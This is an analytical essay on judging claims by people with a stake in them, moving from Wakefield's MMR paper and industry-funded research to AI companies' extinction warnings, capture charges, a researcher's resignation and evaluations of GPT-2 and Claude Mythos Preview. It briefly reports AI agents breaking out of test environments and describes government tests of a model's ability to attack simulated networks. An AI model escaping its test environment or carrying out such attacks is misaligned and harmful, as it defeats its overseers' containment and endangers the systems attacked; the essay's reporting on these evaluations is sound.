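In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and twelve co-authors published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight children linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The paper did not claim to prove a connection, but Wakefield told a press conference that he favoured separate vaccines until researchers had settled the matter. The share of English children who received MMR by the age of two fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04.

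Two years before the paper, the lawyer Richard Barr had hired Wakefield to help build a case against the vaccine's makers. Barr arranged about £50,000 of public legal-aid money for the research, and Wakefield eventually received more than £400,000 for himself. Some of the children in the study were Barr's clients. Wakefield had also applied for a patent on a measles vaccine of his own. The journalist Brian Deer began to reveal this in February 2004, and ten of the co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation a few weeks later. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted the paper, and Britain's General Medical Council struck Wakefield off the medical register for dishonesty and serious misconduct.

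The warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false. In 2002 Danish researchers reported on all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998. Vaccinated children developed autism at 0.92 times the rate of unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24. The ratio was 0.93 in a second Danish study, of 657,461 children, published in 2019.

Discounting Wakefield's claim because lawyers had paid him would have helped, but hardly anyone knew about the payments for six years. Parents in 1998 could easily see that the companies selling the vaccine had a financial interest, and people who dismissed reassurances about MMR for that reason were misled. Readers could find a better reason for caution in the paper itself, which described 12 children whom doctors had referred to one hospital and had no comparison group. Most British toddlers then received MMR at about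 the age when parents first notice autism, so some would show signs soon after the vaccine by chance.

### What sponsorship does to published results

Medical research provides the largest sample of claims by people with a stake in them. Drug companies pay for many studies of their own products, and researchers can compare those with studies funded by others. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that made this kind of comparison for drugs or medical devices. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was written for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence.

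| What Lundh and colleagues compared | How often it occurred in industry-funded studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 times | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 |

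If 60 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 out of 100 industry-funded ones would. The ratio of these two rates was 1.31 in the review's 2012 edition, and adding 27 papers hardly changed it. A 2020 review by Nejstgaard and colleagues found a similar ratio, 1.26, for treatment guidelines, committee reports and opinion pieces whose authors had financial conflicts. The gap was much larger for tobacco, where reviewers with industry ties were about seven times as likely as others to call passive smoking harmless.

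The figure for harms matters most for judging reassurances, but it is also the least certain. Only a few papers had examined it, and the interval includes everything from a bias against the sponsor's product to a very large bias in its favour.

Industry-funded trials did no worse on most standard quality checks, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor can influence the result in ways these checks miss, such as comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival or not publishing a disappointing trial. Companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the extra favourable results are true.

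A bias of this size is a reason to discount a favourable company report, not to treat it as evidence that the drug fails. Suppose half of new drugs work, and independent trials report success for 80% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. A favourable independent report then raises the chance that a drug works from 50% to 73%. If company trials instead report success for 93% of the drugs that work and 54% of those that don't, favourable reports are about 1.34 times as common overall, but a favourable report still raises the chance to 63%. Reversal would require companies to report success more often for drugs that fail than for drugs that work, and nothing in the review suggests that they do.

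Antidepressants are a real example. Companies must register their trials with the FDA before using the results to seek approval for a drug, so researchers can find the trials that were never published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) traced 74 trials of 12 drugs. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and the companies published all but one of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made them look positive. The drugs' average effect was 0.41 on a standard scale in the journals, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's records. Readers would have been about right if they had cut the published figure by a quarter, but further from the truth if they had concluded that the drugs did nothing than if they had accepted the published figure.

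Assuming the opposite of what each sponsor claims leads to contradictions when sponsors compete. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-funded trials, so that olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine and quetiapine beat olanzapine. Those three claims can't all be true, and neither can their opposites.

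A large difference between the results of studies with different funders doesn't show which side is right either. Anke Huss and colleagues reported in 2007 on 59 experiments that exposed people to mobile-phone radiation and measured things like brain activity and reaction times. Of the 12 experiments funded only by the phone industry, four found at least one statistically significant effect, compared with nine of the 11 funded by public bodies or charities. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded in 2024, with moderate certainty, that using a mobile phone probably doesn't cause brain cancer. Anyone who had treated the difference between funders as evidence that phones cause brain cancer was therefore probably wrong. The review doesn't prove the industry's scientists right about short-term effects, because the experiments hadn't looked at tumours.

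### Marks that might separate the cases

If motive alone is a poor guide, other features of a claim might show when to trust someone who gains from it. The table compares the main claims from the five case histories on six of these features. The last column repeats the score for dismissing each claim.

| Claim | Did it serve the claimant's interest? | Independent agreement | Control of the evidence | Checkable predictions | Did the belief come before the interest? | Cost to the claimant | Score |
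|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol is safe | Yes | Some, in 1926 | Almost all with the makers | Few | No | None | Helped |
| Nobody has proved that cigarettes cause cancer | Yes | Little | Outsiders had the main studies, and companies hid their own papers | Few | No | None | Helped |
| CFCs are safe enough to keep making | Yes | Some, around 1983 | Mostly outsiders | Few | No | A few million dollars for research | Helped |
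| CFCs must go (DuPont, 1988) | Partly, through substitutes | Strong | Mostly outsiders | Yes | No | A product line, which it hoped to replace | Misled |
| Greenhouse gases will warm the planet | Partly, through grants | Strong, including Exxon's scientists | Mostly public, with some data withheld | Yes | Mostly | Little | Misled |
| Computers will mishandle the year 2000 | Yes | Strong, from customers' own tests | Each computer's owner | Yes | Yes | None | Misled |
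| Y2K failures will cause a collapse | Yes | Mixed | Scattered, and often private | Few before the date | Unclear | None | Helped |

Checkable predictions and independent agreement best distinguish the cases where dismissal misled people from those where it helped. In the first group, outsiders could test the claim and had found that it held up. In the second, the claimants mostly asked other people for more proof, as Kehoe did with lead, or predicted something that nobody could fully test in advance. But independent agreement is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. A publicly funded committee let leaded petrol back on sale in 1926, and the National Academy's falling estimates of ozone loss made DuPont look reasonable in 1983.

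Self-interest hardly distinguishes the claims that proved right from those that proved wrong. Every claimant in the table had at least some interest in being believed, which is why people questioned their motives. Control of the evidence mattered most for leaded petrol, where the makers paid for nearly all the research, but DuPont was wrong about CFCs even though outsiders did most of the science.

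Programmers had worried about two-digit years before anyone sold repairs, which is some reassurance about the Y2K warnings. But checking whether the belief came before the financial interest would have been a bad guide to Wakefield, who was already publishing suspicions about measles vaccine and bowel disease before the lawyer hired him. It is also hard to judge claims by whether the claimants lost something by making them, because so few did, and DuPont expected to recover its losses.

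Saccharin, irradiated food and MMR fit the two better marks. Independent researchers agreed with the sellers of saccharin and irradiated food, and large studies failed to find the link between MMR and autism that Wakefield had suggested. But all three cases are a weak test because they were already well known for their outcomes.

A cruder rule, believing every warning and doubting every reassurance, would have done nearly as well on the seven claims in the table. It would have been wrong only about the Y2K collapse. But it would have failed on 13 of Mazur's 31 warnings, and on saccharin, irradiated food and MMR, so success on these seven claims is weak evidence that a rule is reliable.

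Five cases are also too few to identify the right marks. Suppose a mark is unrelated to the truth and has a 50% chance of applying to each case, independently of the others. It would have a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating the five cases where dismissal helped from those where it misled. With six such marks, the chance that at least one would do this is about 32%. The real chance of being misled is probably higher, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows how the cases ended and can use vague entries such as "some" and "mostly" to make the marks fit.

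## The charge that AI companies warn for profit or regulatory capture

Several leading AI companies say that their products might one day wipe out humanity, whereas makers of leaded petrol, cigarettes and CFCs spent years saying that theirs were safe. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed it, as did leaders of Google DeepMind and of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

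Critics have asked what AI companies gain by warning about the risks of AI. Nobody can judge yet whether it is right to dismiss these warnings, because nobody knows how advanced AI will turn out. But people can already check what interests the companies have, when they acquired those interests, and whether the warnings serve them.

### Advertising, distraction and capture

The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* collected objections to the statement in the week it came out. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". On this view the warning serves as advertising, because customers will assume that a system capable of ending civilisation can also do routine office work.

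Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, made a different charge against the companies, saying the "sci-fi narrative" distracts people from harms they could start working on now, such as recruiting software that discriminates against women. The editors of *Nature* soon made the same complaint, telling people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

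Critics who allege regulatory capture say AI companies want safety rules because the rules will shut out rivals. Bender suspected that the companies wanted only rules that suited them. Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023, then said days later that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI law was too strict. He soon took that back. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the accusation in October 2025. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology, Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

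Evidence for one of these accusations can count against another. A company that warns of danger to advertise its products wants to impress customers and have regulators do nothing, while a company seeking regulatory capture needs regulators to act.

Kayser-Bril (2026) revived the distraction charge in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published in April by AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group. He argued that in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI law, executives talked about future catastrophe to make current harms look small and to present themselves as the only people who could control their systems. He didn't think they had coordinated this, and wrote that they had probably just seen that the story worked.

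That September, the Associated Press asked analysts and former insiders about the charge, in a report the Los Angeles Times published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the conversation had once again moved away from military systems that already help to kill people. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the companies were courting investors before going public, and "using the safety as the reason" for shielding the largest firms from competition.

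Conrad Stosz had led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models. He pointed out that the companies were offering to write their own auditing terms and choose who would grade them, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works for a private laboratory that does such testing, so he had little to gain from the criticism. His criticism is also easy to check because it concerns what the companies asked for, not their motives.

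### Trump's "hoax"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Two days later Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and described a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology, according to NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*. Gulf News' *'I am the hoax buster'* reported that he compared the fear to "the Global Warming Scam". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) noted that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI.

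Calling a danger a hoax does more than discount the companies' warnings about it. It treats their motives as proof that the danger doesn't exist, which is reversal. Trump also undercut the capture charge by asking why AI firms would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would do that, the firms can't be seeking them for profit.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

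The alarm had grown after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his view that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He wrote that people building AI really believed it could kill everybody by the end of the decade, and that this wasn't a marketing stunt.

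Coxon had less to gain from marketing than most. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and still held shares in OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. A slowdown would probably have made his OpenAI shares worth less. He did gain fame and perhaps a future in campaigning.

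Conservative commentators raised other suspicions. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) pointed to a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and to three professional advocates who reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. It conceded that none of this "necessarily disproves Coxon's claims". In his newsletter Amuse on X, Alexander Muse described Sacks's suggestion that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Muse agreed with Sacks about regulation but admitted that the suggestion was only an allegation.

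When a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered "Not at all." The technology publication Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm had been trying to book interviews for him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an AI-safety group, told the Associated Press that he had advised Coxon before the resignation. Coxon's answer was misleading at best, which is a reason to distrust anything that rests on his word alone.

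Joe Benton, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of human extinction within the decade at more than 10%. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". These people confirmed that the fear inside the company was real, but Coxon brought no new evidence on whether it was justified. When *Wired* asked him if Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." Muse was right to call his account a forecast rather than a disclosure. The organised publicity matters less, since in Mazur's cases it wasn't a sign of a false alarm.

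Muse also looked at funding. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor who led its $124 million funding round in 2021, is associated with a fund that recommended grants of $516,000 and more than $2 million to two of the groups whose staff had promoted Coxon's posts. Muse took this to mean that the company and its critics had the same financial backers. But some of the groups campaigning over AI risk want to pause or ban the technology that Anthropic sells, and an investor who cared only about his shares would be unlikely to fund such campaigns.

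### Are researchers outside the companies worried too?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the fullest reply to the cynics in October 2026. He argued that independent experts are just as worried as those at the companies, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

He supported the first point with a survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms that the survey dates from 2024 and that all respondents had published at a leading AI venue. Alexander described them as mostly academics, though company researchers publish at these venues too.

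The 2023 edition, which used nearly the same method, shows how much the result depends on who answers and what they are asked. AI Impacts received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered one wording of the extinction question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording. Alexander's "over half" is at the top of that range.

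A low response rate skews a survey's results if worried people are more likely to respond. Suppose that 35% of all AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, and that they are twice as likely as their colleagues to fill in the survey. They would then make up 52% of the responses. Self-selected audiences can be much further from the average. People attending a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question. Katja Grace, who runs the survey, answered her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by pointing out that a rival survey had a response rate of only 4%. Hers is the better survey, with a response rate of 15%, but the views of the 85% who didn't respond are still unknown.

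The survey still supports Alexander's point, because even if only a third of researchers were this worried, that would be far more than the companies' publicity could explain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar breadth of concern among 272 experts in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion, a much lower threshold than extinction.

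Alexander also named individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on deep learning, began warning about extinction in 2023. Alexander wrote that neither had been affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who had worked at Google for a decade, although he quit before he began campaigning. Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. These people agree with the companies without sharing the companies' interest. But they did not all reach their view independently. Many had read the same arguments and knew one another, so Fisher's complaint about nineteen studies of the same kind would apply to them too.

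### What the founders said before they had companies

Most of Alexander's dates are correct. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long recorded discussion of AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the subject. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

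Two of Alexander's examples are weaker. Alexander said that Musk had no business ventures in AI when he warned in 2014 of "summoning the demon". But Musk had already invested in DeepMind, though he said he did it to keep an eye on the field. Alexander also quoted Altman's June 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but that "there will be great companies" in the meantime. By then Altman had written to Musk proposing a new AI laboratory that could get ahead of Google.

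These statements make it very unlikely that the founders invented the danger to sell something, but they don't show that the danger is real. People who start AI companies usually expect the technology to become enormously powerful, and people who expect that are more likely to fear it. Suppose 5% of computer scientists believed AI would be both enormously powerful and dangerous, and were ten times as likely as the others to found an AI company. They would make up about a third of the founders, whether or not they were right.

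A warning based on an old belief can also be uninformative. Someone who gave this warning in 2014, before there were any such systems to examine, would probably repeat it in 2026 whatever the systems were like. A founder who always warns out of conviction is no more informative than the consultant in the first section who always warned for a fee. A listener would learn more from the company's test results since then.

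Financial interest may still affect how prominently people express a belief. Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and a long essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors the following month. If he had thought that talk of danger attracted money, he would have had reason to continue it then. By September 2026 he was warning again, when a share sale was expected.

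The early statements are also weaker evidence against the capture charge than Alexander supposed. In the same 2015 post, Altman wrote that governments should regulate superhuman AI, and that ideally the rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". As far as anyone can tell he was sincere, but he was already imagining rules that favoured some developers over others.

### Would the plots work?

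Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb is harder to assess, because companies do sometimes adopt bad plans. The evidence on advertising is mixed. AFP reported that the September 2026 alarm made stocks fall, and City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated Coxon's charges as a burden on Anthropic's plan to sell shares. If danger were good publicity, we would also expect more sellers to use it. But Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that fear of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI.

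A company can profit from talk of AI's dangers, though, by presenting itself as the careful one. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported Amodei's view that Anthropic sells well because businesses want models they can understand and control. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. This motive is more plausible than the one Bender suggested, since it doesn't depend on talk of the end of the world attracting customers.

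AI companies' positions on legislation don't fit Sacks's complaint about start-ups very well. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California safety bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Companies seeking protection from small rivals should have welcomed it. Anthropic supported the state's 2025 law, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

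Sacks had a better argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which nobody can recall once they are released. As Muse put it, a rule that approves only models whose makers can monitor or withdraw them would automatically exclude open ones, however large the maker. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from such a rule. In September, Amodei also proposed that leading companies agree on a common pace, with a government waiver from competition law, and that regulation bind firms that refused to join. Muse was right that "sincerity is not the test" of such a scheme, because a firm, like Yandle's bootleggers, can profit from a rule whatever anyone believes. That is a reason to examine the proposed rules, but it is no reason to doubt the danger.

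### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Researchers have tested the distraction charge more directly than the others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the dangers.

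The items about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment. They didn't make people less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which remained the bigger concern in every group. In the second experiment, people did rate immediate harms as less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

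So ordinary readers can apparently worry about two things at once. But Kayser-Bril and Shoker were complaining about governments, which have limited time and staff, and five news items can't test that complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, raises the same concern about funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at policy and public debate and found the charge "largely unsupported", since attention to current harms had held steady or grown. But that attention may have grown for other reasons, such as the spread of chatbots, and nobody has measured whether it would have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

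### Why didn't tobacco companies try this?

Kayser-Bril contrasted AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and with the nuclear industry, which he said always played down the risk of accidents. He concluded that AI companies had found a "radically new strategy".

His observation supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Tobacco companies denied the danger because admitting it would have driven customers away. If AI companies have the same reason to stay quiet but warn of danger anyway, their warning goes against their own interest and deserves more belief than an outsider's.

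An AI company probably risks less than it seems to when it says a future model might be dangerous, because it admits no fault in the ones it sells now. A cigarette maker who admitted in 1954 that smoking caused cancer would have invited lawsuits from people who were already ill. Kayser-Bril noted that Meta and YouTube, when accused in court of designing addictive products, argued that the evidence was too weak, as the cigarette makers had.

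Several kinds of evidence would help to tell a costly warning from a new way of selling:

| Evidence | If the warning goes against the company's interest | If the warning is a way of selling |
|---|---|---|
| Private papers | Managers express the same fears to each other | Managers discuss the warnings as publicity |
| Customers and investors | Some leave after a warning | More arrive after a warning |
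| The company's own plans | It delays products even when rivals do not | It warns and carries on |
| Rules it asks for | They cost it at least as much as its rivals | Its rivals cannot meet them |
| Harm that has already happened | It reports its own failures promptly | It disputes them and talks about the future |

The companies' private papers would be the most useful evidence, as they were with tobacco and Exxon, but few are public. One account of OpenAI in 2017 counts against the sales theory. Amodei, who then worked there, had hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to prevent an AI arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman evidently saw safety as an obstacle to fundraising. In 2026 Coxon, who had seen both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside and no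 longer held any Anthropic shares, said the fear was genuine.

The companies' own plans are less reassuring. In March 2023 Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, and later that month signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. OpenAI did pause training of its most advanced models in September 2026, after its agents had broken out of test environments. It gave something up by pausing, but it had just been embarrassed and may have had little choice.

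AI companies' warnings are probably more like DuPont's 1988 announcement than an admission that hurts the company making it, so they should raise a listener's belief in the danger only slightly, but they are no reason to lower it.

### Suspecting the people who say the danger is exaggerated

The same question applies to people who are not worried. On the day of the "hoax" posts, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference and agreed there had been too much alarm about AI. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital called the warnings "hyperbolic scare tactics" that hid a political agenda, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. Nvidia sells the processors that AI companies train their models on, and a slowdown would reduce its orders. Gerstner invests in technology companies. Trump had made data centres a main part of his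 economic plans and, as Basu wrote, had come to see the AI boom as his own.

Alexander used this argument too when he mentioned in an aside that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". LeCun held the same opinion long before he had that company, so if Amodei's early statements show that he didn't invent his fears for money, LeCun's show the same about his confidence.

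A listener should give Huang's reassurance as little weight as any other maker's, without treating his calm as a sign of danger.

### Anthropic's share listing and the "MisAnthropic" statement

People who accept the danger have made some of the harshest attacks on the companies' motives. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that the companies' calls for caution were a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for real action. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic" statement. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of having "lobbied for self-serving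 regulation".

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, said Anthropic was boasting to investors that self-improvement was its "competitive advantage". The company's share filing partly supports him. It described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and called this a potential advantage, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. In February Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell short.

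Some signatories had interests that critics could point to. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reported that they included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to both sides, accused the campaigners of attempting their own power grab. But Verdon and Tegmark want opposite things, so no single interest explains why both signed.

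Unlike Sacks, the signatories believe Anthropic's warning that AI could be catastrophic, but they distrust its reassurance that it can build AI responsibly. Motive is a better reason to doubt the reassurance than the warning, because the reassurance is what investors were paying for. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company had just raised $81.3 billion, so his promise is little evidence of how it will act once a delay becomes expensive.

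Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their IPO price on a day when American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were plainly not scared off. But they were buying a fast-growing company, so the price doesn't show whether what Amodei says about extinction made them value it more or less.

Within about a week, Wilcox (2026) renewed the capture charge in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, accusing Anthropic of using fear to win limits on chip exports and open-weight models. The Center for AI Safety thinks Anthropic wants too little regulation, alleging that the company tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York.

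Anthropic's public letters on the 2024 California bill can be cited both for and against the charge. In July, Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed new state agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. In August, after legislators had made many of the changes, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill.

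## AI risk claims that can already be checked

Nobody can yet test a warning about extinction. But AI companies have also warned that their models could replace office workers and help people write fake news, break into computers and make biological weapons, and outsiders have gathered evidence on all four warnings. Where that evidence doesn't settle whether a warning was true, we score the dismissal of it as undecided.

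### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes coherent passages of text, but released only a version 8% the size of the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, says the company feared that people might use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear. OpenAI did stand to gain from attention, because in March it set up a profit-making arm to attract investors.

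The first part of the warning was that GPT-2 could write text convincing enough to fool people. Researchers at Cornell University tested this in partnership with OpenAI, and VentureBeat reported that more than 70% of readers found GPT-2's text credible as a *New York Times* article. OpenAI gave the figure for real articles as 83%.

The second part was that people would misuse the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and phishing. Futurism concluded that the company "may have overstated the threat". That was premature, because the public had access only to the smaller versions until the November release. OpenAI also admitted, in a passage Sophos (2019) quoted, that it could not be aware of every threat.

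The release of the full model was a better test. If withholding it had prevented serious harm, some of that harm should have appeared once anyone could download it. No major malicious campaign using GPT-2 has come to light since, although a successful one might be hard to detect. People later used much stronger models for spam and propaganda, so OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading but expected the danger too soon.

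Dismissing the warning as publicity therefore gave people a more accurate view of the harm from releasing GPT-2, but a less accurate view of whether a machine could write believable fake news.

### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave access to a coalition of large technology firms. In *Mythos or mirage*, a blog post for the security consultancy Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) told security staff to "look past the marketing".

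The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It had been running the same hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with earlier ones. The law firm Stephenson Harwood noted that AISI's job was to find out whether the model was a real step forward, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which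 involved industrial equipment.

The simulations were easier than real attacks in some ways. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems but couldn't say how it would do against well-defended ones. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, concluded that Anthropic's claims were still unsettled. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought the same results supported Anthropic. Both were right, because Willison was assessing the claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws, while Quinn was assessing the claim that it was a fundamental threat to cybersecurity.

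Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was roughly in line with the existing trend. AISI tracks that trend by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this time was doubling every 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

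AISI put the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have brought it to about 40 minutes by April 2026, but Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The comparison is rough because six tasks are very few, AISI had timed few people doing them, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

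The sceptics have a better case on software tasks in general. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures performance on these tasks in a similar way. AISI calculated from METR's results that the doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, so the model barely changed the trend. GPT-5.5's results also suggest that Anthropic had no unique breakthrough.

The sceptics gave a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was a break with the past, but a model near the trend can still be dangerous. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so a model exactly on the trend could carry out attacks that no model could manage the year before.

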